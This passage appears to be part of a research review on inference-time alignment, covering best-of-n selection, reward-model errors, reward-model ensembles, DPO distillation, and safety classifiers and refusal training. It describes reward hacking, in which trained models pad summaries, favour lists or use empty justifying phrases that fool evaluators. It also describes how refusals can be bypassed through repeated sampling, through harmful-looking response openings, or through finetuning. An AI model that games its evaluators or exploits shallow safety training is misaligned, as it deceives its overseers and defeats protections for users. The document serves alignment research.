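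Their main result is that this problem reduces to the usual KL-regularized one with a transformed reward. The method converts each raw score into the calibrated reward, the response's rank among the reference model's responses, and then applies a function that depends on the sampling procedure. For best-of-n, a short calculation shows that as long as the policy stays close to the reference model, the benefit of making a response with calibrated reward u more likely is proportional to u²ⁿ⁻¹, plus a constant that does not matter. For best-of-4 this is u⁷, which is 0.48 for a response at the 90th percentile and less than 0.01 for one at the median. The model should therefore learn to produce excellent responses more often, even if its poor ones get worse, since best-of-4 will usually discard those.

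The same approach works in reverse for safety. An attacker who sends a request n times and keeps the most harmful reply is running worst-of-n. The transformed reward is then −(1−u)²ⁿ⁻¹, which is steep at the bottom of the ranking and almost flat elsewhere, so training concentrates on eliminating the worst replies. However, this approach requires the developer to know in advance which procedure will be used. A model trained for best-of-4 may be a poor choice for a product that can draw only one reply per request.

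### When the reward model is wrong

The main objection to best-of-n as a standard is that the results in its favour assume the reward used for selection is the one that matters. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption. They distinguish an unknown true reward from the reward model's estimate, both between 0 and a maximum R. They assume the estimate has a mean squared error of ε² on the reference model's responses, and ask how far the true reward of the selected response falls short of a good comparison policy's.

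The answer depends on coverage, written κ here, which measures how readily the reference model produces what the comparison policy would. If the comparison policy is the reference model restricted to its correct answers, and the reference model is right one time in five, then κ = 5. Once n is large enough relative to κ, the shortfall of best-of-n is at most a constant times

R · κ · log(R/ε²) / n + √( n · ε² )

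The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows with n, because best-of-n can multiply the probability of any response by up to n, including one that the reward model badly overrates.

Suppose a reward model is accurate except on one response in 1,000, which is worthless but gets the top score. The mean squared error is only 0.001. Best-of-10 returns such a response 1 per cent of the time, best-of-1,000 does so 63 per cent of the time, and best-of-5,000 almost always does.

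Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can lose about as much as the second term, by constructing cases in which it does. This worst-case result does not mean that every imperfect reward model ruins best-of-n at large n. They also prove that even the best choice of n can leave a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best achievable by any method is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. The gap closes, apart from a logarithmic factor, if the comparison policy never makes any response vastly more likely than the reference model does. The exact solution to the KL-regularized objective can also miss the best achievable rate, whatever the value of β.

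Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, replaces the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. The resulting policy multiplies the reference model's probability by

max( 0, (r − λ)/β )

where r is the reward model's score, β now weights the χ² penalty, and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The algorithm draws n responses and uses them to estimate λ. It then goes through candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, returning the first it accepts. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the score, so it can never exceed 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11, and the overrated responses in the example would appear at most 1.1 per cent of the time under this policy. More samples bring the algorithm closer to it without adding pressure on the reward model.

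The experiments show the harm from a large n more clearly than the benefit of the pessimistic method. They covered school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry questions of a general knowledge test (MMLU), with four reward models. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini model by 5.6 per cent relative to a single draw, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the largest reward model, best-of-8,192 did slightly better than the pessimistic method, gaining 13.1 per cent against 12.4. Huang and colleagues say that many of the differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours their method, because they tuned its β but kept n fixed at 8,192. They point out that answers in these tests are either right or wrong, and under their theory a well-chosen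 n should be nearly optimal in that case.

Aminian and colleagues respond with an analysis of soft best-of-n, the variant that picks among the n candidates at random, favouring high scores more strongly as β falls. They convert both the true reward and the estimate into ranks between 0 and 1. This removes a weakness in the earlier analysis, where a reward model that orders every response correctly but on a different scale counts as inaccurate. They also assume that the highest possible rank is attainable. They measure the reward model's error by

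ε_β = β · log E[ exp( (r* − r)² / β ) ]

where r* is the true reward and E is the average over the reference model's responses. This is the tilted average from Beirami's earlier work on training losses, applied to squared errors with t = 1/β, so it moves from the mean squared error towards the largest one as β falls. Their bound on the shortfall is

√ε_β · ( √κ₁ + √κ₂ ) + √( 2 · log( 1 + (κ₁ − 1)/n ) ) + β · log κ₂

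Here 1/κ₁ is the probability that the reference model produces a response the reward model ranks top, and 1/κ₂ is the same for the true reward. Lowering β reduces the last term but makes the bound more sensitive to the reward model's worst errors. Ordinary best-of-n is the limit at β = 0, where only the worst error counts. An intermediate β can therefore give a better bound than best-of-n when the reward model is faulty, but best-of-n has the better bound when the reward model is perfect.

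Unlike the bound from Huang and colleagues, this one does not grow with n, but the two results do not conflict. In the example with one overrated response in 1,000, the largest error is 1 from the start, so the newer bound allows for the failure at every n. The newer bound is also very loose. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the reference model gives a top response one time in 20, the reward model mislabels 5 per cent of responses, and n is 256. The bound is then about 9 for best-of-n and 5 for soft best-of-n at its best setting, although the shortfall cannot exceed 1. For long answers, where even the best response is extremely rare, κ₁ and κ₂ would be far larger. The theory gives a reason to expect smoothing to help but does not usefully guarantee how much it will help.

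Aminian and colleagues also tested the idea with Olmo-2 1B, a small open model, on prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, with GPT-4o judging the results. With a weak reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the damage. Using a strong reward model helped far more than smoothing a weak one, raising normalized harmlessness scores from about 0.5 to 0.85, while all scores with the weak model lay between roughly 0.48 and 0.52. The pessimistic method performed about as well as soft best-of-n, which is simpler to run. Both need a suitable β, which the researchers found by trying a range of values.

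Adam Block, a co-author of the original objection, has since narrowed it. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by true win rate, and the reward model's error by how often it misorders two responses from the reference model. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the pessimistic method can be arbitrarily worse. They observe that in the earlier experiments, a tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed the pessimistic method in accuracy or the number of samples needed. Too large an n still leads to reward hacking, so they propose a variant that penalises candidates the reference model rarely produces. They prove that this variant's performance does not decay as n grows.

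Best-of-n therefore remains a fair standard if whoever runs the comparison uses a judge other than the reward model to choose n. Setting n as high as the budget allows can make best-of-n look worse than it is. Choosing n is harder in a deployed system because, as Huang and colleagues note, it may be impossible to know where the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt.

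## Reward models and safety training on unfamiliar inputs

Combining the scores of several reward models should reduce the reward hacking that comes with a large n if the models make different mistakes, because a response that one model overrates is unlikely to score as well with the others. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how much this helps. Beirami was a co-author but not one of the four core contributors.

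### What ensembles gain and what they miss

The researchers pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five copies at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They finetuned each copy five times per task with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and writing news summaries consistent with the article. The researchers used best-of-n on the first two tasks and PPO on all three.

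For the Reddit and dialogue tasks, the reward models learned from human choices between two responses, using the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

1 / ( 1 + exp( r(x,y₂) − r(x,y₁) ) )

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same number to every score for a prompt changes nothing. This is harmless in a single reward model but not in an ensemble. If one member scores every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others, the lowest score always comes from that member, and the other four have no effect. The researchers therefore added a small penalty on the square of r(x,y₁) + r(x,y₂) during training, which pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero.

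On held-out human judgements, the 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate. The largest summarization models averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on the responses that best-of-n selects. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose by 2.21 over a single draw. The same summaries gained 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and only 1.68 when scored by models with other pretraining seeds. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the model that picked the summaries. PPO increased the disagreement between reward models, especially when β was small.

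Ensembles recovered some of this loss. With the largest reward models and best-of-64, averaging the scores of five models with different pretraining seeds gave a win rate of 90 per cent on Reddit summaries, compared with 87.3 per cent for ensembles that varied only in finetuning and 85.3 per cent for single models. The judge was an even larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of these models' errors. The pretraining ensembles also did better on summaries when the judge was PaLM 2, which was trained differently, but on dialogue the difference between the two kinds of ensemble was not significant. Averaging usually worked as well as more cautious rules, such as taking the lowest score.

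With PPO, pretraining ensembles again had the best reward–KL tradeoff, but some reward hacking remained. With the smallest reward models, lowering β from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced the judge's average score for the pretraining ensemble's summaries from −0.34 to −0.82, although a lower β should have increased reward.

Some changes were also obvious in the text but not in the judge's scores. About 8 per cent of the dialogue responses in the preference data were lists, but after PPO with an ensemble, roughly half of the model's responses were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When the model was trained for factual consistency, its news summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, so there were fewer details that could be wrong. In each case, training against the individual members of the ensemble mostly produced the same change.

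Combining reward models' scores corrects an error only if some of the models don't make it. If all five models in an ensemble overrate lists by one point, the average, median and minimum scores for lists are also one point too high. A penalty for disagreement doesn't help either, because the models all make the same error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization makes shared errors more likely by moving the policy far from the training data, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

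### Why the evidence on ensembles differs

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had reached a more optimistic conclusion two months earlier in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their ensembles had five members that differed only in finetuning seed. They combined the members' scores by taking either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, both rules "practically" eliminated overoptimization, meaning that true quality did not start to fall as n increased to 12,500. With PPO, both rules also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which considerably reduced performance.

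Coste and colleagues used a reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, both to label the training data and to measure the final quality. Because this model's scores defined what counted as good, the experiment could not detect a fault that the model shared with the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human judgements and found the lists and the padding by examining the responses. Their more cautious conclusion is therefore the better guide to practice.

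Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues later proved, in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), that a policy optimized for the average of k reward models earns nearly as much true reward as one optimized for the true reward directly, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The proof assumes that the reward models are independent draws whose errors average out to zero on every response. If reward models typically overrate lists, adding more of them makes the average converge on a score for lists that is too high.

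Their analysis also shows that the effect of such errors grows quickly as β falls. Before rescaling, overrating a response by one point multiplies its probability by an extra factor of about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 0.25.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measured the overlap. If k evaluators each have error variance v, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

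v · ( 1/k + ρ · (k−1)/k )

If k evaluators have errors with variance v and pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average error goes to zero as k grows when ρ = 0, but never falls below ρv when ρ is positive. In the researchers' tests, averaging four evaluators reduced the variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would have. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of evaluators would do no better than 1.8 independent ones. The true figures may be somewhat better, because the researchers measured errors against another learned evaluator, and its mistakes look like errors shared by all the evaluators being tested.

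Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar overlap when language models act as judges. Nine of them were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when less than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

Afrin and Shihab also proved that the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the evaluators share. If lists are really one point worse than assumed, but every evaluator overrates them by one point more than assumed, the scores are the same as if both assumptions were correct. No calculation on the scores can distinguish these two cases, so finding the error takes outside evidence, such as a human check or a known correct answer.

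An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) fits this result. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics. The reward was the average log-probability that four evaluators gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. The evaluators came from four model families, which should make them more diverse than copies of T5 with different seeds. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the reward kept climbing, because the model had learned to use empty justifying phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. In runs with a single evaluator, adding the correct answer to its prompt for just 1 per cent of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

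Ensembles still brought modest gains in the newer studies. Afrin and Shihab had a very small model write 32 answers to each mathematics problem and used five evaluators to choose among them. Averaging the evaluators' scores led to a correct choice for 10 per cent of the problems, although 37 per cent had a correct answer among the candidates. Across all the ensembles they tried, using five evaluators instead of one improved the result by 2.8 percentage points. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average.

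Running several reward models also takes more compute than running one. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) instead trained a reward model with several specialized components and merged their weights into one ordinary model. At 1.1 billion parameters, the merged model generally did better under PPO than ensembles of four. Measured quality still peaked and then declined. The evaluator had also been trained on the same preference data, a weakness Eisenstein and colleagues had warned about. None of these experiments optimized a frontier-size model against an ensemble, so it is unknown how much ensembles help at that scale.

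### Distilling reward models into the policy

DPO has no separate reward model to combine with others, which causes its own problem. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues analysed this problem and proposed a remedy in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024). Beirami was again a co-author outside the core group.

DPO treats β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) as the policy's implicit reward for a response, and trains the policy so that the preferred response in each pair has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. Most preference datasets contain only one judgement per pair, which the training loss treats as a preference that everyone would share. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit rewards grows towards infinity. β affects how fast the gap grows but does not stop it from growing.

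The DPO loss also depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Suppose the reference model gives both responses a probability of 0.1, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.001 and the rejected one to one in a billion. The loss improves, although the model now produces the preferred response a hundred times less often. Fisch and colleagues proved that if no response appears in more than one pair and the model is flexible enough, some policies that minimize the DPO loss almost never produce any of the preferred responses. Those policies put nearly all their probability on text that is not in the training data.

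The remedy is to train an explicit reward model first and then give the policy a finite target. For any two responses to a prompt, the distillation loss is

( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − β · log[ π(y₁|x) · π_ref(y₂|x) / ( π(y₂|x) · π_ref(y₁|x) ) ] )²

The last term is the difference between the policy's implicit rewards. The loss is zero when this term equals the difference between the reward model's scores. With a score difference of 2 and β = 0.5, the policy should raise the odds of y₁ over y₂ by a factor of exp(4), or about 55. Raising them further increases the loss. The constant Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both responses. If the training pairs cover every possible response, the policy that minimizes this loss is π*, the solution of the KL-regularized objective.

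Training stays nearly as simple as DPO. Developers can compute all the scores in advance, and the policy doesn't have to generate any text during training. The pairs need no human labels beyond those used for the reward model, which can be larger than the policy.

A policy distilled from one reward model inherits that model's faults, so Fisch and colleagues also developed a pessimistic version that uses a set of plausible reward models. It looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across the set, measured as the gain in reward over the reference model minus the KL penalty. They proved that, among the policies that are each optimal for one reward model in the set, the one with the smallest D_KL(π_ref ‖ π) is a solution. This divergence reverses the usual order of the two models, so it penalises a policy heavily for rarely giving responses that the reference model often gives. In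 practice, the training loss is the smallest distillation loss across the set plus a multiple of this divergence.

The choice of reward models matters a great deal. A small set may not contain a good one. If the set is very large, at least one model will give a low score to almost any change, which keeps the policy close to the reference model.

The main experiment used Reddit summaries with deliberately biased preference data. A reward model, treated as the true standard, relabelled all the pairs. The researchers then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. The standard tended to favour longer summaries, so the hardest training sets were those in which shorter ones usually won.

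In sets where the longer summary won no more than half the time, every distillation method significantly outperformed DPO and IPO, and the pessimistic version with five reward models was generally best. In sets where the longer summary won more than 60 per cent of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. On dialogue data without an added bias, the gains were small. The ensemble version won 65.8 per cent of comparisons with the reference model, against 64.2 per cent for DPO.

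The ensemble's success depended on knowing what the bias was. Its five reward models were trained on subsets that differed in how often the longer response was preferred, so at least one was likely to be free of the bias in the full training set. When the researchers built an ensemble from successive checkpoints of one reward model, they saw no gain. A developer who doesn't know which feature is misleading can't design the ensemble this way, and the lists and copied passages in the earlier study were discovered only after training.

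### Safety classifiers and safety training

Safety systems face the same difficulty when new kinds of harm appear after training. Developers often use a classifier to detect text that breaks a rule, and normally need thousands of examples for each rule. When a new slur or type of attack appears, they may have only a handful.

In *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2023), Balashankar, Ma and colleagues, including Beirami, looked for a way to train safety classifiers on just five examples of a new rule. Their method adds the 100 most similar examples from the data for existing rules and trains on all 105. It adjusts only about 50,000 parameters and leaves the 62 billion of the underlying PaLM model fixed, which reduces overfitting.

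One test used moral judgements of everyday actions and held out one of five moral rules each time. The researchers measured F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. For the rule on degradation, F1 rose from 16.5 without any examples of the new rule to 38.2 with similar examples added. Adding 100 random examples instead gave only 19.6, so most of the benefit came from choosing similar ones. In a test on toxic comments, the probability that the classifier ranked a random threat above a random harmless comment rose from 0.71 to about 0.9.

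These are large improvements, but an F1 below 40 is still too low to rely on. The held-out rules also overlapped with the existing ones (the labels "toxic" and "obscene", for example, had a correlation of 0.68), so the method may help less with harms unlike any in the old data.

Deliberate attacks are harder to defend against, because attackers change their approach when an old one stops working. Human attacks are effective training data but expensive to collect, so in *Break It, Imitate It, Fix It* (2023), Aradhana Sinha, Beirami and others used a limited number of them to train a generator of similar examples. They then trained classifiers on both the human and the generated attacks. This made the classifiers more robust to later rounds of human attacks in tests of hate speech detection and logical inference. As with the safety classifiers, the added data helped only when it resembled the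 real problem, and artificial attacks that did not imitate human ones made robustness worse.

Language models trained to refuse harmful requests have a similar gap. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024), Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues found that models that refused a harmful question often answered naturally worded questions on the same subject. Beirami was not involved in this study.

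Beirami took part in a study that offers a partial explanation. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Xiangyu Qi and others, won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR 2025. It compares models before and after safety training and finds that the training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response. Those tokens usually determine whether the model refuses. If a response begins as though the model were complying, the later tokens differ much less from what the original model would have written. The KL divergence for a whole response adds up the divergences at every token, so it does not show where they occur.

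Qi and colleagues tested two remedies. The first adds training examples in which a response starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, so that the model learns to recover partway through. This made the model more robust to several common attacks. The second addresses finetuning a safe model for a new purpose, which can erase its refusals even when the new data are harmless. It limits how much finetuning can change the probabilities of a response's first few tokens, which preserved more of the original safety training.
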